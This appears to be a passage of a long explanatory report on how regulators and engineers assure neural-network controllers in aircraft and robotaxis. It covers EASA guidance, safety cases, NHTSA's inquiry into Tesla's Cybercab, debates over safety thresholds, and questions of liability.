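Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so a network that flies without human supervision is outside its scope. EASA also restricts the jobs a network may do under supervision. Aviation grades components from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept only grade C and below for networks trained on labelled data, and only grade D for those trained on unlabelled data. It plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

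Tools used on the ground could face lighter requirements. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if people independently verify everything it produces. For example, if a network looks for cracks in X-rays of aircraft parts, an inspector who examines every X-ray herself doesn't depend on it. If she examines only the X-rays it flags, she relies on it not to miss cracks in the others, and somebody has to show how many it misses.

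In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and reinforcement learning. EASA accepted comments until 12 August. The draft discusses operations with no person present, but it doesn't authorise airlines to conduct them.

None of these concept papers is binding. EASA took the first step towards formal rules in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the EU's AI Act. The work builds on Issue 02 and its first two levels, according to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. In its September paper, EASA still described the first as a proposal and did not mention a second. By late November, neither a final version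 of the first nor the text of the second was known to have appeared. Until the rules exist, EASA can handle individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules don't cover.

### The joint standard and the FAA

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details, as they do with DO-178C for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, to be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee published a list of gaps in the existing standards in 2021, and EUROCAE opened a draft of the new standard for public comment in August 2025. Slides that month from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given 31 December 2026. No published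 version was known by late November.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The agency wants to begin with low-risk uses and build on experience. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so a company can't use it as a checklist for approval.

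Britain's Military Aviation Authority similarly recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on models that stay fixed and operate within a defined domain (MAA, 2025). NASA's F-15 networks would not have met that recommendation because they adjusted their weights during flight.

### Approval before sale in Europe

In the EU, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A national authority, usually with help from a testing organisation called a technical service, examines the documents and tests sample vehicles.

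UN Regulation 157, which the EU and many other countries apply, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver looks away but stays ready to take over. As Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) notes, this is much narrower than driverless city traffic. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles fills part of that gap, but limits approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The manufacturer has to pass tests, explain how its design deals with hazards, and let inspectors audit how it manages safety.

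UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that again requires an audit, a safety case, tests and monitoring in service. They planned to vote on it in June 2026. UN regulations normally take at least six months to come into force after adoption, so this one was very unlikely to apply to any car before 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If the company hides safety information or gives false information, it commits a crime, and senior managers can be personally liable. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

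### What the Cybercab inquiry examines

In the United States, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. Cars don't need type approval, but NHTSA can investigate if it doubts a manufacturer's certification.

Tesla certified the Cybercab this way, and NHTSA opened its inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day paid rides began. One question listed in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. A week later, the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. An officer who signs a false answer could face criminal charges, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

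NHTSA's hardest request for Tesla concerns Standard 135, which requires that a foot control activate the brakes, because the Cybercab has no such control. NHTSA also asked about mirrors and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them. Federal law prohibits a manufacturer from disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA proposed changing the brake rule for automated vehicles in June 2026, but the existing rule applies until the agency finishes the rulemaking.

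Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation of the standards under which the Cybercab complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab violates any standard.

None of these questions concerns how well the car drives. A brake standard can show that a car stops quickly once something applies the brakes, but not that the network will apply them for a child. Tesla could win or lose the dispute over pedals regardless of how safe its software is. A standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024 comes closer to testing driving, because it checks whether new cars brake automatically for a dummy pedestrian, but manufacturers have until 2029 to comply. Otherwise, the agency deals with bad driving mainly through investigations and recalls once the cars are on the road, as it did when Waymo's cars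 passed school buses.

State governments add some checks. Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026) reports that Texas has required driverless operators to obtain an authorisation since May 2026. To get one, they must declare that they meet federal rules, carry insurance and a data recorder, and show that the car can bring itself to a safe state. The state can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. A state agency imposed California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving.

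### The Zoox exemption

Zoox also began by certifying that its robotaxis, which lack manual controls, met federal standards. NHTSA investigated the certification and closed the inquiry in August 2025, when it let Zoox run the vehicles for demonstration. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles fully met federal standards.

Zoox then applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards. It had to argue that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA agreed in July 2026 and allowed up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. Zoox can't sell them to the public, and it must publish maps of where they operate and report crashes and inappropriate stops, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

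NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to ensure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The same month, he had warned driverless-car companies about vehicles interfering with emergency services. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its cars because they might not detect heavy smoke. An exemption based on equivalent equipment would not have revealed that weakness, and the reporting conditions might reveal it only after the cars had encountered smoke on a public road.

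Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case and would raise the yearly limit on exemptions from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles per manufacturer. As of late November, Congress was not known to have passed it.

### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A full safety case can run to thousands of pages, but a single branch of the argument is easy to follow.

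| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On its permitted streets, the car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 school buses that are flashing red lights |
| Evidence | It stopped and waited in all of 3,000 staged and simulated encounters |
| Assumption | The encounters resemble real ones, and the cars run the software that engineers tested |
| Possible defeater | A later release changes how the car predicts what other road users will do |

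If the assumption holds, 3,000 successes in a row support the claim with 95% confidence. A defeater is a reason to doubt either the claim or the argument for it. A video of the car driving past a bus would be direct evidence against the claim. If it turned out that engineers had run every test in daylight, the claim might still be true, but the tests would not support it for driving at dusk.

Waymo blamed a similar software release for its school-bus problem in 2025. A developer could answer the defeater by repeating all 3,000 encounters before each release. But in January 2026 a Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote worker gave it the wrong answer, and tests of the software alone would not have revealed that danger. The argument therefore also needs a branch with evidence about remote workers.

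Each claim that a safety case depends on adds doubt. If there are 20 claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 80%.

### Standards for the argument

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard has long lists of hazards and mistakes that a developer must consider or give a reason for leaving out, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. Developers also have to choose measurements that would reveal false assumptions once the vehicles are in service. For the school-bus claim, a company could count how often its cars move while a bus's red lights are still flashing.

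The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in 2024. According to the standard, as quoted in slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, nobody can yet give detailed process or product requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The standard therefore calls for each project to make its own argument that the risk is acceptably low. A company can follow the standard in full and still have to persuade a regulator that its argument is sound.

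AMLAS, a method that the University of York published in 2021, gives more help with a single learned component. At each of its six stages (scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment), the developer fills in a template for part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) follows the method and presents a complete safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians. The system ran only in a simulator, so its developers could define every pedestrian and street in its domain, which no robotaxi company can do.

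Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes the 12 acceptance criteria the company uses to decide whether to release new software. They cover predicted collision risk, tests of collision avoidance, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic rules, cybersecurity, and cars that get stuck or block traffic, among other things. Waymo didn't publish the numerical thresholds, so outsiders know what it measures but not which results would make it hold back a release.

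### Whether a good process shows a good product

Critics object that this paperwork describes how people built a controller, while passengers need to know how it drives. D'Amour and Heller's 50 image networks are good evidence for this objection, because the same training process produced them all, yet they performed differently on pixelated pictures. An auditor who checked only the data and the training would have had no reason to prefer any one of the 50 over the others.

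Aviation has long accepted evidence of how ordinary software was developed, and airliners have an excellent safety record. But engineers following that process also read the code, and they have decades of experience with how the resulting programs behave in flight. Learning assurance has no comparable history. EASA partly makes up for this by requiring tests of the finished network, but those tests have the same limits as any others. Its decision to exclude the most critical jobs for now is easier to defend than a claim that good data management makes a network safe enough for them.

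A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct and had left more than 40% of the hazards on their list open.

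Defenders of safety cases reply that a process doesn't have to prove safety to be useful, because it shows where evidence is missing. The Nimrod case partly supports them, since the open hazards were on paper and anyone who read the list carefully could have seen that the work was unfinished. In the school-bus example, engineers who have written down the assumption about software versions can see which tests an update makes out of date, which they couldn't learn from a table of miles and crashes. But a list of hazards will still omit any that nobody thought of.

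A regulator can therefore reasonably refuse permission because of a serious gap in the safety case, but shouldn't grant it just because the case looks complete. She also needs results from tests that the developer could not have tuned the network to pass, and crash data once the vehicles are in service.

### Who checks the developer's case

The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, and approved it without checking it properly. So an independent checker also needs the time, the skill and a reason to object.

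Aviation authorities review a manufacturer's evidence but can't repeat all the work behind it. During the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. EASA advises authorities to ask early what they can review directly and what needs an independent assessment. They will probably need more outside help with neural networks, because judging whether a million pictures represent the conditions a system will operate in is new to them.

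In Europe, manufacturers usually pay the technical services that test their cars. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the developer if the company protects them from pressure. In the United States, no federal official has to approve a driverless car's software before the car carries passengers, so the first outside check may come from a state agency, an insurer or a crash investigator.

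The public can check very little. Tesla answered NHTSA's questions about the Cybercab by the 30 October deadline, but its public letter contains only one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported the letter a week later. The only substantial document in the public file is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA's chief counsel will decide whether Tesla must publish any of its answers.

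## How safe is safe enough, and who decides

Even if Tesla published answers that established exactly how often the Cybercab would kill someone, somebody would still have to decide whether that rate was low enough. Governments and engineers use several limits, and a car could meet one and fail another.

### Candidate thresholds

| Threshold | What it requires | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Less harm per mile than human drivers cause in comparable conditions | A German government ethics commission, in 2017 |
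| As safe as a careful driver | No more harm than careful and competent drivers cause | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| No unreasonable risk | No particular danger that the maker should have removed | Car regulators in the US and the EU |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Every risk reduced until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth | British safety law |
| Aviation's limit | At most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | Makers of critical airliner systems |

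Engineers say a self-driving car has a "positive risk balance" if it is safer than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions the stricter options of comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers or allowing no losses that are the car's fault.

How safe a car must be to match the average driver depends heavily on the country. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives recent rates of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A car that only matched American drivers would have about 2.6 times the death rate of British drivers.

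An automated car can also be safer than average because of its equipment. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the national fleet, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars might have even fewer deaths with human drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the brakes make up for the harm the computer driver adds.

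In practice, regulators apply the two "reasonable" standards to each danger separately. A car ten times safer than human drivers could fail them if its maker had left in a fault that was cheap to fix. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines the opposite case, a city where every car drives like a typical 18-year-old. The streets would be more dangerous than they are today, but investigators might find no specific defect that would justify a recall.

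Aviation's limit is far stricter than any of these. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used equals one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving at 25 mph, so the airliner limit is about 270 times lower per hour. Some of the gap exists because a catastrophic failure can kill everyone on an airliner, but each passenger is still far better protected than a person in a car.

### The case for early release

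In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argue that waiting for automated cars to be nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. Their model uses a person's assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve to estimate yearly deaths with and without automated cars. RAND notes that the model doesn't predict any of these things itself.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Kalra and Groves, compares releasing autonomous vehicles early with waiting in 500 scenarios, two of which it describes in detail. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most.

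| | Release when 10% safer than human drivers | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. The lives saved in a year equal the deaths expected without automated cars, multiplied by the share of miles those cars drive and by the fraction by which they reduce deaths per mile. If expected deaths stay at 37,000 a year and the other two quantities rise linearly, early release saves about 780,000 lives and waiting saves about 400,000. RAND's totals are higher because its scenarios include growing traffic, but the ratio between them is nearly the same. Only about 7% of the lives saved by early release are saved before 2035, while the cars are still imperfect.

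The argument therefore depends mostly on early release making good cars common sooner. If engineers could make the cars nearly perfect by 2035 using small fleets and simulation, a cautious regulator could release them then instead of in 2040. In the same rough calculation, waiting would lead to about 240,000 extra deaths instead of 380,000. The number is still large because people replace their cars slowly.

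Events since 2017 suggest that driverless cars can improve without mass sales. Nobody could buy one in 2020, yet Waymo's injury rate fell far below the benchmark for human drivers with a fleet of a few thousand cars.

The assumption that cars will become 90% safer is also uncertain. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes a study of more than 5,000 crashes, in which perception errors alone caused 23% and incapacitated drivers another 10%. Automated cars that took the same risks as people, such as driving too fast for the conditions, might prevent only that third. If this were the most that cars could achieve, a regulator who insisted on 90% would never approve them, which supports Kalra and Groves's case against perfectionism. Waymo's record suggests that a cautious controller can prevent much more than a third of crashes, at least on the streets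 where it operates.

Nobody could confirm a 10% reduction in deaths before release, since detecting even a 20% reduction would take about 11 billion miles of driving. A regulator who approved cars on the expectation of a 10% reduction might therefore approve cars that were slightly less safe than human drivers.

Kalra herself didn't recommend releasing cars the moment they beat the average. She told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right answer was probably somewhere in between. RAND disclosed that her spouse had worked on Google's driverless cars and co-founded a company that developed its own, and said this had not influenced the research.

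### When the average hides the victims

Koopman accepts that automated cars should cause less harm overall, but he thinks they must meet other conditions too to be safe enough. He imagines American road deaths falling from 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every victim a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. He expects the public would reject such cars despite the 30,000 lives saved.

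Even if the public would be angry, its anger could be unjustified. Koopman's better argument is that a single safety total lets a gain for one group cancel a loss for another, even if the second group never agreed to the trade. He would set a separate minimum for each kind of safety, so that a low death rate among passengers could not excuse a high one among pedestrians. He compares this to people in a sealed room, who need both air and water and can't make up for a lack of water with extra air.

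Koopman and Widen list six conditions:

- less harm than human drivers cause in comparable conditions and vehicles
- no shift of risk onto vulnerable groups
- almost no driving that would count as negligent in a person
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour
- fair treatment of the people affected, including openness about crashes and about who is accountable

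Risk can shift between neighbourhoods as well as between kinds of road user. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that 11 of the 74 incidents of robotaxi interference reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Residents there faced more than their share of the interference, though the figure doesn't prove that the cars drove worse there, because fire crews are also unusually busy in the area.

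The condition about negligence covers mistakes that a competent person would not make. If a controller runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, its good average safety record is no defence, just as saving 1,000 lives would not entitle a person to kill someone. This is a strong reason to compensate the victim and fix the fault, but a weaker reason to take the cars off the road, since human drivers would replace them and also run red lights.

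Checking many groups separately also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a regulator checks 20 groups and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, a car that harms no group more than human drivers do would still fail at least one check 64% of the time. The regulator should therefore choose a few groups in advance and count injuries, which are more common than deaths. Waymo's injury record shows no shift of harm towards pedestrians.

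### Fifty deaths instead of a hundred

In a hypothetical city of a million people, human drivers kill 100 people a year and an opaque controller would kill 50. Some of those 50 would have been safe among human drivers, and nobody can explain why the controller fails to avoid them. Whether the controller is safe enough depends largely on how the 50 deaths are divided between the city's 100,000 cyclists and everyone else.

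| Who drives | Cyclists killed | Others killed | Yearly risk to a cyclist | Yearly risk to anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Controller, risk spread evenly | 5 | 45 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Controller, risk shifted to cyclists | 30 | 20 | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 45,000 |

Someone who counts only lives would accept the controller in either case. She needs to know that next year's death toll will be similar to this year's, even if she doesn't know why those deaths happen. The controller's opacity makes that harder to predict. If nobody knows what causes the 50 deaths, a new release or the first snowfall might raise the toll to 500. If the chance of such a year were above one in nine, the controller would kill more people on average than human drivers do.

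Cyclists haven't agreed to share the road with the controller, but they never agreed to share it with human drivers either. Requiring everyone's actual consent would rule out all traffic. A more practical test is whether each person would agree if she knew her own risk. If the risk is spread evenly, everyone has a reason to agree, including those who will later die. If it shifts to cyclists, they have a reason to refuse, and the other 900,000 residents can't consent for them. The city could offer cyclists something in return, such as separate lanes.

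In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. People's objections count one at a time, so many small ones don't add up to outweigh a large one. If the city uses the controller, each cyclist can object to an extra risk of 2 in 10,000 a year. If it keeps human drivers, each other resident can object to an extra risk of about 0.8 in 10,000. The cyclist's objection is larger, so on this view the city should not use the controller, even though it would save 50 lives.

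If the risk is spread evenly, nobody has an objection in advance, but the city must still face the family of a woman the car hit when a human driver would have avoided her. Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about whether to compare people's risks beforehand or what happens to them afterwards. If risks are compared, the city can tell the family that the controller halved the woman's risk, as it did everyone's. This justifies people's decision to use the car, though it doesn't explain why the car failed to stop. The family could reasonably reject this answer if the company hadn't run an affordable test that would have revealed the fault.

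### What people say they would accept

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like her. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

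That first survey didn't let people rate themselves below average, so the researchers asked another 896 people to rank themselves against other American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them. People were also less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety. Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

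In a third study, the researchers told some of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants ranked their own driving about 12 percentile points lower than the others did, and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars were about the same. This suggests that overconfidence may not be why people demand so much of self-driving cars. The two may be correlated simply because some people give high numbers to every question.

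Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people about different levels of risk. They concluded, according to Koopman and Widen, that the public might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars about 100 times as safe.

Surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, measure fear more directly. Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. In early 2025 about six in ten American drivers were still afraid, and 13% said they would trust such a car. All these surveys record what people say, and many riders become comfortable after trying the cars.

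### Which attitudes are mistaken

A driver who wrongly thinks she is safer than the car could die because she chose to drive herself. But The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* points out that a driver who really is much better than average would be right to refuse a car that is only slightly better than average. This is also a good reason to use the careful driver as the threshold, because sober and attentive people would otherwise face more danger by switching.

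Algorithm aversion is harder to judge. A passenger who knows that two rides are equally safe has no safety reason to prefer the human driver. But survey respondents may doubt the self-driving car's safety figure, with some reason, because a single software update can change it. A regulator also has reason to be stricter with a fleet than with one driver, because the cars in a fleet share the same faults.

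People also react strongly when a safety device causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants chose between a vaccine that failed to protect 2% of people and one that failed for only 1% but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People willingly chose the first, though it left them almost twice as likely to be harmed. That choice looks like an error when someone is choosing her own vaccine. Anger at a company that promised safety and then hid a known fault is different, because it is a response to what the company did.

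Public fear is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous a car is. A regulator should still ask what people are afraid of, since they may have noticed a problem that the average risk doesn't show, such as a shift of risk to pedestrians.

### Who answers for a death

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines could leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. People are normally responsible for a machine's actions only if they can predict and control them, and the makers of a machine that learns its behaviour cannot do either well enough. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm.

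Matthias was especially concerned with machines that keep learning in use. A robotaxi company trains its network, tests it and chooses when to release it, so it has more control than his argument assumes. The company can't predict which pedestrian its cars will hit, but it knows they will sometimes hit one. English and American courts have long held the keeper of a tiger liable if it mauls a visitor, whatever the reason for the attack.

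Insurers don't need an explanation either. Jang estimated the risk from 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles without examining the network.

Some of Matthias's gap remains, because a company can owe damages without deserving blame. If it tested its controller thoroughly and the controller still killed someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no one did anything wrong, though grieving relatives may find that hard to accept. The greater danger in practice is that the wrong person gets blamed. Koopman and Widen use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, and their main example is Uber's safety driver in Tempe. A remote worker who gives a robotaxi the wrong answer could be blamed in the same way.

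The law assigns liability differently from place to place.

A 2018 British law requires the insurer to pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim doesn't have to show what went wrong inside the network.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can challenge the presumption. National traffic laws also apply. In Germany, the keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries the car causes, even if the keeper is not at fault.

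**United States.** *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) noted that the federal government had set no rules on liability or insurance for automated vehicles, and both still depend largely on state law. A victim can claim that the car was defective, but may have to show that a safer design was possible, which could require expensive experts if the fault lies in a neural network. Koopman and Widen propose a simpler approach, in which a court would ask whether a person who drove the same way would have been negligent and, if so, hold the manufacturer responsible. The victim would need to prove only how the car drove, for example that it ran a red light.

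When a person supervises a car's driving system, a jury may divide the blame for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and had looked away from the road. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

Airlines already work under a liability rule that would suit an opaque controller and would apply unchanged if a neural network were flying. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes them liable, without proof of fault, for up to about $200,000 for each passenger killed or injured in an accident. Above that sum, an airline must pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

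### Who sets the limit

Liability can give a company a reason to be careful, but being able to pay for deaths doesn't entitle it to decide how many are acceptable. Industry standards leave much of that decision open. Koopman and Widen quote the car industry's definition of unreasonable risk, which refers to "valid societal moral concepts" without specifying who determines them. Under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case, usually the developer, defines what counts as acceptable.

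Passengers who have honest figures can decide for themselves whether to accept the risk. Bystanders can't avoid the cars, so an authority that answers to them has a better claim to set the limit on risk than a company that profits from the rides. In Britain, Parliament chose the careful and competent driver as the safety standard, while American companies make more of the decision themselves.

It is less clear which level of government should decide. Koopman and Widen ask whether states or national governments should be able to stop cities from imposing their own limits, such as a ban on testing near schools. City officials know the local streets, and residents bear the risk, but any company would find it hard to meet a different threshold in every suburb. A national or state authority could set the minimum, and cities could add restrictions where they can point to a particular local danger.

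Whoever sets the safety standard should publish it before the crash figures come in. Otherwise a company could choose a comparison that its cars pass, and an opponent could raise the standard each time the cars met it.
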